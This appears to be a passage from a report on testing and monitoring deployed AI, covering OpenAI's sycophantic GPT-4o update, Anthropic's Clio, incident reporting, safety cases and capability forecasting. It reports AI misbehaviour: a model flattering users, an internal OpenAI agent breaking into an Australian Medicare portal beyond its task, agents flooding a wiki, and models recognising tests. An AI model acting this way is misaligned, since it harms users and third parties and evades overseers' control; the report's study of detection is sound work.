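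A two-week trial with 1 per cent of users has about a 94 per cent chance of producing a report of the common fault, but only a 3 per cent chance for the rare fault. A higher reporting rate, d, would raise both chances. For example, the hospital could start its note-taking assistant on one ward and have a second doctor check every note for the first fortnight, which would bring d much closer to 1.

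### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had generally done well in automated tests, and that the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. None of the release tests measured it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company decided that the good results outweighed the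 testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The test relied on users' approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. The training had a similar weakness, because one change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

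OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed from the start of the release to the end of the restoration.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release checks. A simple test could show a model the same flawed business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results look good and the only evidence of the problem is testers' impressions.

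### Conversations about mental distress

In the update, OpenAI also said that asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common in the previous year. The company already tested how its models answered questions about suicide. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, meaning users' dependence on a model for support, but this work was not yet part of the release checks.

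OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same percentage showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people.

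At the same time, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models.

The estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare, so small changes in how OpenAI identifies them can change the figures considerably. The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in distress may turn to it for help. To test whether ChatGPT contributes to distress, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

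### Who holds the data

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) distinguish three kinds of information: where organisations have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Different organisations usually hold the three kinds, and each kind gives a partial picture.

| Information | Example for the note-taking assistant | Who usually holds it | What it can miss |
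|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | How many hospitals use the model, and how many requests they send | The company that runs the model on its servers | Copies on private computers, and what each request was for |
| Application use | How often doctors correct an allergy | The software firm | Other firms' products, and errors that nobody corrects |
| Impacts and incidents | A patient's reaction to the wrong drug | The hospital, regulators and patients | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the assistant |

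The company that runs a model is not always its developer. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral developed and Microsoft offers on its servers. Microsoft receives the usage data, but its customers may expect it to keep that data confidential.

Stein and colleagues argue that the three kinds of information are most useful together. Suppose the developer updates its model on 3 March. The software firm sees doctors correcting twice as many allergy entries from that day, and the hospital treats two patients for allergic reactions later in the month. With only its own records, the hospital might attribute the two cases to chance, and the firm might think that doctors had become more careful. The combined records give the developer, the firm and the hospital good reason to suspect the update.

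Medicine already has such a system. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations of individual patients with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. Stein and colleagues want governments to take a similar role in AI by requesting data from companies and using it in decisions about risk. But they note that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries, so a government may need more than a reporting system to get the same benefit.

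### How Clio summarises conversations

A developer can learn a lot from its users' conversations, but they contain private information and there are too many for staff to read. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, in which language models read the conversations and staff see mainly summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her complain about her father's care home:

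1. A model notes features of the conversation, such as its language and topic, and leaves out private details. It might record the topic as "write a complaint about elderly care".
2. Clio turns the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups it with others nearby.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
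4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to letters of complaint.

Analysing 100,000 conversations in this way cost about $49. To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and had it sort them. It put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

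This accuracy is good enough to rank the most common uses, but estimates of how common a rare use is can be badly wrong. Suppose one of 20 categories contains only 0.1 per cent of conversations. If Clio spread its 6 per cent of errors evenly across the categories, it would wrongly place about 0.3 per cent of all conversations in that one, making it look about four times its real size. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than artificial ones, because people change the subject.

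The researchers also audited Clio's results for 5,000 real conversations and found no groups with private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later used a local copy of the system and artificial medical conversations to show, in *CLIOPATRA*, that Clio's protections can fail. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections.

### What Clio finds and what it misses

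Clio can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and no request broke Anthropic's rules. Clio put the requests in one large group, and staff then discovered that the accounts were working together to produce spam. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

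In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested the model for dangers beforehand but did not expect to have thought of them all, so it also used Clio to look for unexpected patterns in how people used the new feature.

Clio can also help test other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations by how worrying they were, then compared its ratings with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications and about the fighting strength of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal kinds of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

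Clio isn't suitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several companies' models may also go undetected. Clio provides no information on what people do after a conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues state that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Their published results also exclude business customers, so they would not cover the hospital's assistant.

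Outside researchers have gained some access to this data. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, ran a pilot in 2026 in which three outside institutions designed their own studies. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 sessions of Claude Code. METR's sample covered the days before and after a model release, so METR could compare the two periods. The pilot again left out business customers and software that calls the models directly. The Claude Code sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, and these people may use the product differently from those who refused.

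### Flaw reports and incident databases

Users and outside researchers often find problems that a developer's own analysis misses. A flaw report describes a weakness in a system and how to reproduce it, while an incident report describes something that has happened. A researcher who discovers that the hospital's assistant omits allergies whenever two people speak at once has found a flaw, even if no patient has been harmed.

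*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting of AI flaws is far less developed than reporting of software vulnerabilities. It proposes a standard form for reports and disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action. It also proposes a way to send each report to every organisation the flaw may affect, because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

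Developers do not always disclose the problems they know about. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI admitted that it had not made the episode public, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment.

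Incident databases collect cases from public sources. The AI Incident Database, for instance, lists an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal as a single incident with several reports attached. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run similar collections. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that each database has its own criteria. One expert they consulted complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

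These databases help people learn what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of entries alone. That also requires the share of failures that people report and the total number of uses, which the databases lack. For example, two hospitals might each produce 100,000 notes a year, with 100 serious errors at the first and 500 at the second. If staff report 30 per cent of the errors at the first hospital and 2 per cent at the second, the first files 30 reports and the second files 10, so the safer hospital appears three times as dangerous.

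A hospital can estimate how often its notes omit an allergy by comparing a random sample with the recordings, including notes nobody has complained about. If doctors checked 1,000 notes and found two omitted allergies, the estimate would be 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. For most harms, nobody has done such a check. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens and how severe it is remains limited.

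### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

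| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
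| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because of the time difference.

OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs for misaligned behaviour. The Australian government had not noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). To detect the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to check on its agents while they worked, or the agency would have had to recognise an intruder on its server.

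OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later, although a company needs to check a finding before it raises an alarm. It also emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. A call to the agency's head of security would probably have been quicker.

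The agent was working on an internal evaluation, so a programme that monitored only released products would have missed the attack. The harm appears to have been small, but the portal remained open to the same attack for the 12 weeks that its owner was unaware of it.

### Monitoring duties

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep monitoring a model with systemic risk after they release it. They must gather information on whether the risks are still acceptable, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. They must also give independent evaluators adequate access to the released model and update their report to the AI Office when the evidence changes.

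The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. If a five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. The rule would not have affected the 54 days before that, and it does not require the developer to tell the victim.

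Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act separately require providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. These providers can watch their own product in use, which the developer of the underlying model often cannot.

The United States has published research on monitoring but no equivalent duties. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories, which the hospital could apply as follows:

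| Category | Question for the note-taking assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still record allergies correctly? |
| Operations | Is it available during busy clinics? |
| Human factors | Do doctors still correct its mistakes? |
| Security | Does it obey instructions hidden in a patient's documents? |
| Compliance | Does it store recordings as privacy law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are doctors who rely on it losing the skill of taking notes? |

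Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also said that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a monitor detected something unusual. The report mainly collects such problems and does not test solutions, so a hospital could use its categories as a checklist but would have to find its own methods and limits.

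### What the developer cannot see

Organisations that deploy a model may be unable or unwilling to tell the developer what goes wrong. Rao and colleagues found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that developers' privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Deployers also don't fully know how their own staff use AI, because staff sometimes use it through personal accounts that their employer cannot monitor.

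A deployer could often send useful information without sending private records. The hospital might report the model version, the kind of error, how many notes its doctors checked and how many of those contained the error. The developer could then compare error rates between hospitals. It would still need a reason to trust the figures, since a hospital that fears bad publicity may look less carefully for errors.

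Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Stein and colleagues point out that when a customer runs one through a cloud company, that company still receives usage data, so some monitoring is possible. When people run the model on their own hardware, the developer may learn of a problem only from a flaw report or the news.

### Whether monitoring can replace missing tests

Tamkin and colleagues and Stein and colleagues claim that monitoring reveals risks which tests before release cannot fully predict. This does not mean that a developer can release a model with few tests and rely on correcting the problems that users find. In the formula for expected failures, even if people report every failure, so that d is 1, at least one failure has to happen before the developer can respond.

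This is often acceptable for harms that people can easily undo. If the hospital's assistant starts to write clumsy sentences, doctors will complain, the firm can restore the old version, and nobody will be much worse off. Testing for every stylistic fault before release would cost more than it is worth.

A developer cannot rely on learning from the first failure if that failure could help someone make a biological weapon, because the damage might be very large and the person misusing the model would have no reason to report it. Monitoring, such as classifiers that screen conversations, may still catch an attempt in time, but the developer has to test those classifiers before release as well.

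Many harms lie between these extremes, and they can look more reversible than they are because the old software can be restored. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, but it could not undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Developers should therefore judge reversibility by the effects on people. If an assistant might omit a patient's allergy, that means testing it before any patient depends on it, then starting on one ward with extra checks.

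Monitoring also fails when nobody recognises the harm. An applicant whom a CV-screening tool unfairly rejects usually sees neither the score nor the other applications, so a company could wait years for a complaint. It has to look for the bias itself, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It can do this before release and gains nothing by waiting.

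Other harms are almost impossible to test for before release. Emotional reliance, for example, may take months to develop, and no developer is likely to delay a release for that long. Monitoring is the main source of evidence for these harms. To prepare for it, the developer can measure how the previous model's users behave and decide which results would lead it to change or withdraw the new model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once the weights are published, so it needs to do more of its testing beforehand.

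## What coverage should be expected to achieve

Neither testing before release nor monitoring afterwards can find every failure in time, so developers and deployers have to decide how much their tests must show before they rely on them. Some evaluators treat every test as a spot check, while others try to predict how a model will perform on untested tasks.

### Reading the results as spot checks

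Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good safety tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to build more. Developers, government institutes and other evaluators who talked with Apollo broadly agreed that the tests for any one area of risk covered only a few of the ways harm could occur. On this view, a clean result should be treated as a spot check rather than a rigorous assessment. Apollo did not interview these groups systematically, but later audits of benchmarks found similar gaps.

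A small research team may need several months to produce one good set of tests, and the set can still contain errors. Many of the 2,294 software problems in SWE-bench turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, so skilled engineers had to check the problems in a corrected version by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in the corrected version, and reported that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests.

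Evaluators also have no principled way to measure how hard they have tried to draw out a model's abilities. Apollo compares this with the search for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Developers presumably search for jailbreaks at length before release, yet users have found one within hours or days of almost every recent launch.

In 2024, Apollo believed that more money, people and time would solve all these problems. It estimated that running tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort, so a funder who pays only for running them leaves most of the work unfunded. Extra money would certainly help with missing tests, but it is less clear that it would help with evaluation awareness, which later hampered Apollo's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Adding more tests that the model could recognise as tests would not have solved that problem.

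A random sample of the hospital's notes can put a limit on the error rate for all of them, so the term "spot check" understates its value. The term suits tests of dangerous capabilities much better, because evaluators choose the scenarios and attackers may choose others.

Calling a test a spot check also doesn't tell the hospital whether it may start using its note-taking assistant.

### Evidence for one claim and one decision

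Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often have to answer that kind of question with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. For the assistant, the main claim might be that doctors can safely use it to draft outpatient notes. The smaller claims would include that it rarely omits an allergy and that doctors notice when it does. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure, with a series of claims about misalignment.

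Palia and colleagues apply the same approach to a single claim and a single decision. They reject any universal passing score because different decisions need different evidence. If an AI office assistant sends out even one confidential file, that justifies a repair. To choose between two models, a company needs results from matching tests. To give the assistant access to real files, it also needs evidence about the mail system, the staff who approve messages and the likely attackers.

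A safety case that depends on many claims can look stronger than it is. Suppose ten independent claims must all be true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A reviewer who checks the claims one at a time might accept each one and still approve a case with about a 40 per cent chance of containing a false claim.

The people who write the case also usually want approval. They can choose a claim that their evidence happens to support, such as "the assistant performed well on 600 consultations in English", when the hospital needs to know about all its patients. Palia and colleagues try to prevent this by having the organisation first state the decision, then work out what would have to be true to justify it, and only then design the tests. Someone independent, or a group from several departments, challenges the argument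 before anyone acts on it. This process makes it harder to substitute an easier claim, but it depends on a reviewer with the time and authority to object.

### Predicting success on untested tasks

A case for one claim has to start again whenever the task changes. If tests could predict performance on new tasks, evaluators would not need to cover every use. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, attempt this with a method called ADeLe. (They are not the group that compared simulated users with people.) The method has four steps:

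1. A language model rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or above.
2. Evaluators give the questions to the model they want to assess and plot its success rate at each level of demand. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
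3. For a new task, the language model rates the demands in the same way. If the task needs level 4 in logical reasoning and the model has an ability of 2, it will probably fail, even if it is strong in everything else.
4. For a more precise forecast, the evaluators train a simple statistical program on past ratings and results. It then estimates the probability that the model will succeed on each new question.

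A classic psychology puzzle shows how the ratings work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires understanding that she falsely believes the marble is still in the basket, so the puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Most questions demand several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. When the researchers measure an ability at level 3, they therefore use only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3. They then fit a curve like those used in educational testing, where θ is the model's ability, b is the demand of the question and a sets how steeply success falls:

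P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals demand, the formula gives a probability of one half.

The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the chance that a forecast gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. They compared ADeLe with two programs that worked directly from the text of the questions. One was a language model trained to forecast success, and the other was a simpler program that used embeddings.

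| Questions to forecast | ADeLe | Trained language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks like those in the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models. ADeLe's advantage is largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where it matters most, but even there it puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The larger drop for o1 is a concern because the leading models now reason in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues think that harder and more varied questions would improve the forecasts, since their collection had few questions at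 level 5 or above.

A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy of the method's forecasts on new tasks as about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, the 0.88 reported for GPT-4o is an AUROC for familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. Deployers should therefore not assume that 88 per cent of the method's forecasts will be right for their own tasks.

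Even without forecasts, evaluators can use the ratings to find gaps in difficulty that a list of topics would not show. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one. Some benchmarks on reasoning about time contain almost no difficult questions. The hospital could rate a sample of its own consultations and check whether its tests include questions as demanding as the hardest consultations.

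On new benchmarks, the forecast success rates differed from the actual ones by about 4 percentage points on average. That is precise enough for choosing which tasks to try first, but not for predicting rare failures. A hospital that can accept a missing allergy in only one note in 10,000 couldn't use these forecasts to check whether a model meets that limit.

### From capability to harm

ADeLe predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, and whether success is good or bad depends on the task. A reliable forecast that a model could carry out a cyberattack it had not been tested on would be valuable evidence of danger. But the study used benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and law, so it does not show that the forecasts would work for attacks. To predict misconduct such as deception, an evaluator also needs to know the model's propensities, which Zhou and colleagues leave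 to other researchers.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to propensities. More ability rarely causes a failure, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. A note-taking assistant that is too willing to go beyond what it knows may invent a dose, and one that is too cautious may leave out a dose that the doctor stated clearly. The researchers therefore give each question an acceptable band, from l to u, and multiply two curves of the earlier kind:

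P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and A adjusts the result so that a model in the middle of the band has a probability of 1. In one of their examples, a model with a preference for red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference would make it choose the wrong pot, but the preference would have to be much stronger if the blue pot held $200.

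Researchers measured four tendencies in 12 models: a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They used instructions to push each model towards one extreme or the other, and in most cases the measured tendency moved as intended. They then tested whether adding the tendencies other than colour preference to ability ratings improved forecasts on six ordinary benchmarks. For benchmarks left out of the training data, the average AUROC rose by 0.019, with increases for ten of the 12 models. For benchmarks represented in the training data, it rose by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

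The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is probably real, though small. But the researchers were still predicting correct answers, so the result does not show that the method can forecast harm.

A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides rating guides and 8,376 test questions for 28 propensities. These include tendencies that sound closer to harm, such as a need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended band of levels, and another rated them without seeing that band. The rated band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and both of its ends were within one level of the intended ends for 83.2 per cent.

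This comparison shows only that the two language models interpreted the guides in broadly similar ways. Romero and colleagues did not use the questions to measure any AI system, and they state that nobody has an independent standard for the right bands. A developer could use the battery to look for tendencies worth investigating, but a good score would not yet justify a release.

### Testing the most serious harms first

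Since nobody can reliably predict harm in untested uses, evaluators have to choose what to test. One sensible rule is to test the model itself for severe harms that almost any application could enable, and each application for ordinary harms that depend on its design and users. Within each group, evaluators start with the largest expected harm, because tests that cover 90 per cent of a model's traffic may miss most of the harm.

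This division has practical reasons. The developer can hire biologists and run the model without safeguards. Evidence that the model can help someone make a weapon is also relevant to every product built on it. It would be wasteful for thousands of small firms to repeat such tests, and dangerous to give them all the means to do so. But the developer does not have the hospital's recordings or doctors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) likewise concludes that laboratory tests of a model are valuable but need to be supplemented with tests in the context where the model is used.

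| Possible harm | Where to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | The model, then its safeguards | An attacker can choose any application |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | The model and each application | The tendency comes from the model, the damage from the tools |
| Leaving out an allergy | The application, with doctors | Recordings, instructions and checks all affect it |
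| Clumsy sentences | Mostly after launch | Staff notice them and can correct them |

Lee and colleagues' results show where the rule fails. GPT-5.2 gave far more harmful answers to plain chemistry requests inside DrugAgent than by itself, which a developer would have missed by testing for severe harms only on the model. Applications with specialist tools or databases therefore need their own tests for the severe harms those tools could enable. The maker of a text editor that corrects spelling can usually rely on the model developer's tests.

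A second difficulty is that evaluators can only rank the harms they have thought of, and they may rank those wrongly. OpenAI knew about sycophancy before its sycophantic update but did not rank it highly enough to test for it. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on the highest-ranked harms will learn little about the lower-ranked ones and nothing about those missing from the list. It makes sense to set aside perhaps a tenth of the budget for randomly chosen uses and for testers with no assigned subject. This testing will usually find less per hour than specialists working on known dangers, but it can show that the ranking is wrong.

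### Limits on use, liability and regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubts that better tests would be enough. It interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024, and concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model or its applications are safe. The rules proposed at the time let companies choose which tests to run and did not require them to act on a bad result. Some interviewees said that evaluations did not always affect companies' practices or release decisions.

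The Institute therefore wants regulators to have powers to investigate models and applications independently, and possibly to block the release of unsafe ones. It also recommends incident reporting, monitoring after release and more involvement from the people an AI system affects. Regulators could keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

This addresses a weakness that the other approaches share, which is that a safety case or a risk ranking improves a decision only if the decision-maker is willing to say no. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it could still release a model after a bad result.

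But if existing tests cannot show whether a model is safe, a regulator that relies on them may block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. The Institute ranks mandatory testing before sale as the least practical use of current evaluations, behind exploring which risks deserve attention and investigating a particular company or model. It points out that strong theory helps to establish that a safety test is valid in aviation and medicine, and that there is no comparable theory for general-purpose models.

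Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, could give companies a reason to look for failures that no regulator has listed. It works best when the victim can identify the cause and the company can afford the damages. A patient who receives the wrong drug may be able to trace the error to a note, though the hospital, the software firm and the developer may then blame one another. An unfairly rejected job applicant may never learn of the error. After a catastrophe, no company could pay for all the damage.

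Limits on use can reduce harm even when nobody has predicted the failure. If the assistant has no permission to change prescriptions, it cannot save a wrong dose in the prescribing system, whether the cause is a noisy recording, an attacker or a fault in a new model version. The hospital needs to test that the limit works, but this is much easier than testing every possible cause. A limit also blocks useful work, so the hospital has a reason to relax it as evidence accumulates.

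### A record for the note-taking assistant

A single decision can combine these approaches. Palia and colleagues propose a form for this, the Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record, which has 13 categories, from the proposed decision to the conditions for a new test. The following shortened version for the hospital uses invented figures.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed decision | Use the assistant for all 500 notes a day |
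| Claim this requires | At most one saved note in 10,000 lacks an allergy that the patient has reported |
| System | The current model version, instructions, microphones and filters, with read-only access to patient records |
| Evidence on the assistant | No omissions in 600 recorded consultations, all in English, with patients from two wards who have allergies |
| Evidence on the doctors | They caught 12 of 20 allergy omissions planted in other notes |
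| Left open | Other wards, other languages, telephone calls, and whether doctors become less careful over time |
| Verdict | The evidence partly supports the claim for two wards and does not support it for the rest |
| Decision | A 90-day trial on the two wards, with restrictions |
| Person responsible | The hospital's medical director |

The hospital tested the assistant only on patients with allergies, because a note cannot omit an allergy that the patient does not have. With no failures in 600 consultations, the upper limit on the failure rate for these patients is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. If one patient in five has an allergy, the limit for all notes is 0.1 per cent. To reach the same limit with randomly chosen patients, the hospital would have needed to check 3,000 notes.

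The claim is about saved notes, so it also depends on how many omissions the doctors catch. They missed eight of the 20 planted omissions, or 40 per cent. Multiplying the limit of 0.1 per cent by this share gives 0.04 per cent, or one saved note in 2,500, which is four times the rate the hospital can accept. The study of the doctors was also small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 per cent for the share of omissions caught. At the lower end, the limit would be about one saved note in 1,600. The true rate may be far lower than either figure, but the hospital has not shown that it is.

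If doctors do catch 60 per cent of omissions, the hospital needs a limit of 0.125 per cent for patients with allergies. Showing that takes 2,400 consultations without a failure, 1,800 more than the hospital has. The two wards together produce 100 notes a day, about 20 for patients with allergies, so a 90-day trial could supply these cases if staff compare each allergy patient's note with the recording. Staff would also find out whether the assistant works on a busy ward.

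The trial is safe enough to run only because of its restrictions. The assistant cannot change the allergy list in the patient's record, and doctors must prescribe from that list, never from the note alone. When a patient mentions an allergy for the first time, it is not on the list yet, so doctors have to add it themselves during the consultation. The assistant also does not run when the consultation is in another language.

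A new model version, different instructions, new microphones, a new tool, another ward or another language would each require new tests, as would a confirmed omission. If the software firm changes the model on day 60, the hospital can add the notes from the last 30 days to the earlier ones only if it can argue that the change does not affect how the assistant records allergies. Otherwise, it has to start counting again. The hospital might reasonably ask the firm to postpone the update until the trial ends, unless the update fixes a security fault.

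Palia and colleagues want every record to end with a short synthesis that connects the evidence to the decision. The hospital's might read: "For the current version on two wards, the tests partly support the claim that doctors will save at most one note in 10,000 that omits a reported allergy. They do not cover other wards or languages. We will therefore run a restricted trial for 90 days and repeat the tests if the system changes." A manager could learn from this synthesis alone what the hospital may do and which questions remain open.

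### How to state and renew coverage

The hospital's record suggests what buyers, regulators and the public can reasonably expect of any developer or deployer. First, a statement of coverage should include what nobody tested. A Polish-speaking patient learns more from "we have not tested it in Polish" than from "we evaluated the assistant in 12 languages". A developer that gives a percentage should also state which list of uses it worked from, and how and when it weighted them. It might say, for instance, that its tests covered 90 per cent of consumer traffic in June, excluding business customers and software that calls the model directly.

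When tests find no failures, organisations should also report the limits of that result. For a random sample, they should report the number of tests, the population the tests were drawn from and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. A red team should instead report how long it searched, what access it had and which methods it tried.

Every test result should have an expiry date, because some changes go unnoticed. A hospital will usually know when it adds a tool, but it may not know that its doctors have stopped reading the notes carefully. The date should depend on how quickly the system and its users change and on how much harm an outdated result could do. A result for an assistant that drafts letters might expire after a year, and one for an agent with access to patient records after three months.

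After an update, the hospital could renew its result by rerunning 300 of its old cases instead of repeating every test. If the updated assistant fails in one case in 50, the chance of seeing at least one failure is over 99 per cent. If it fails in one case in 1,000, the chance is only about 26 per cent. A short rerun can catch a large change, but it cannot show that the assistant meets the strict limit the hospital needs for allergies.

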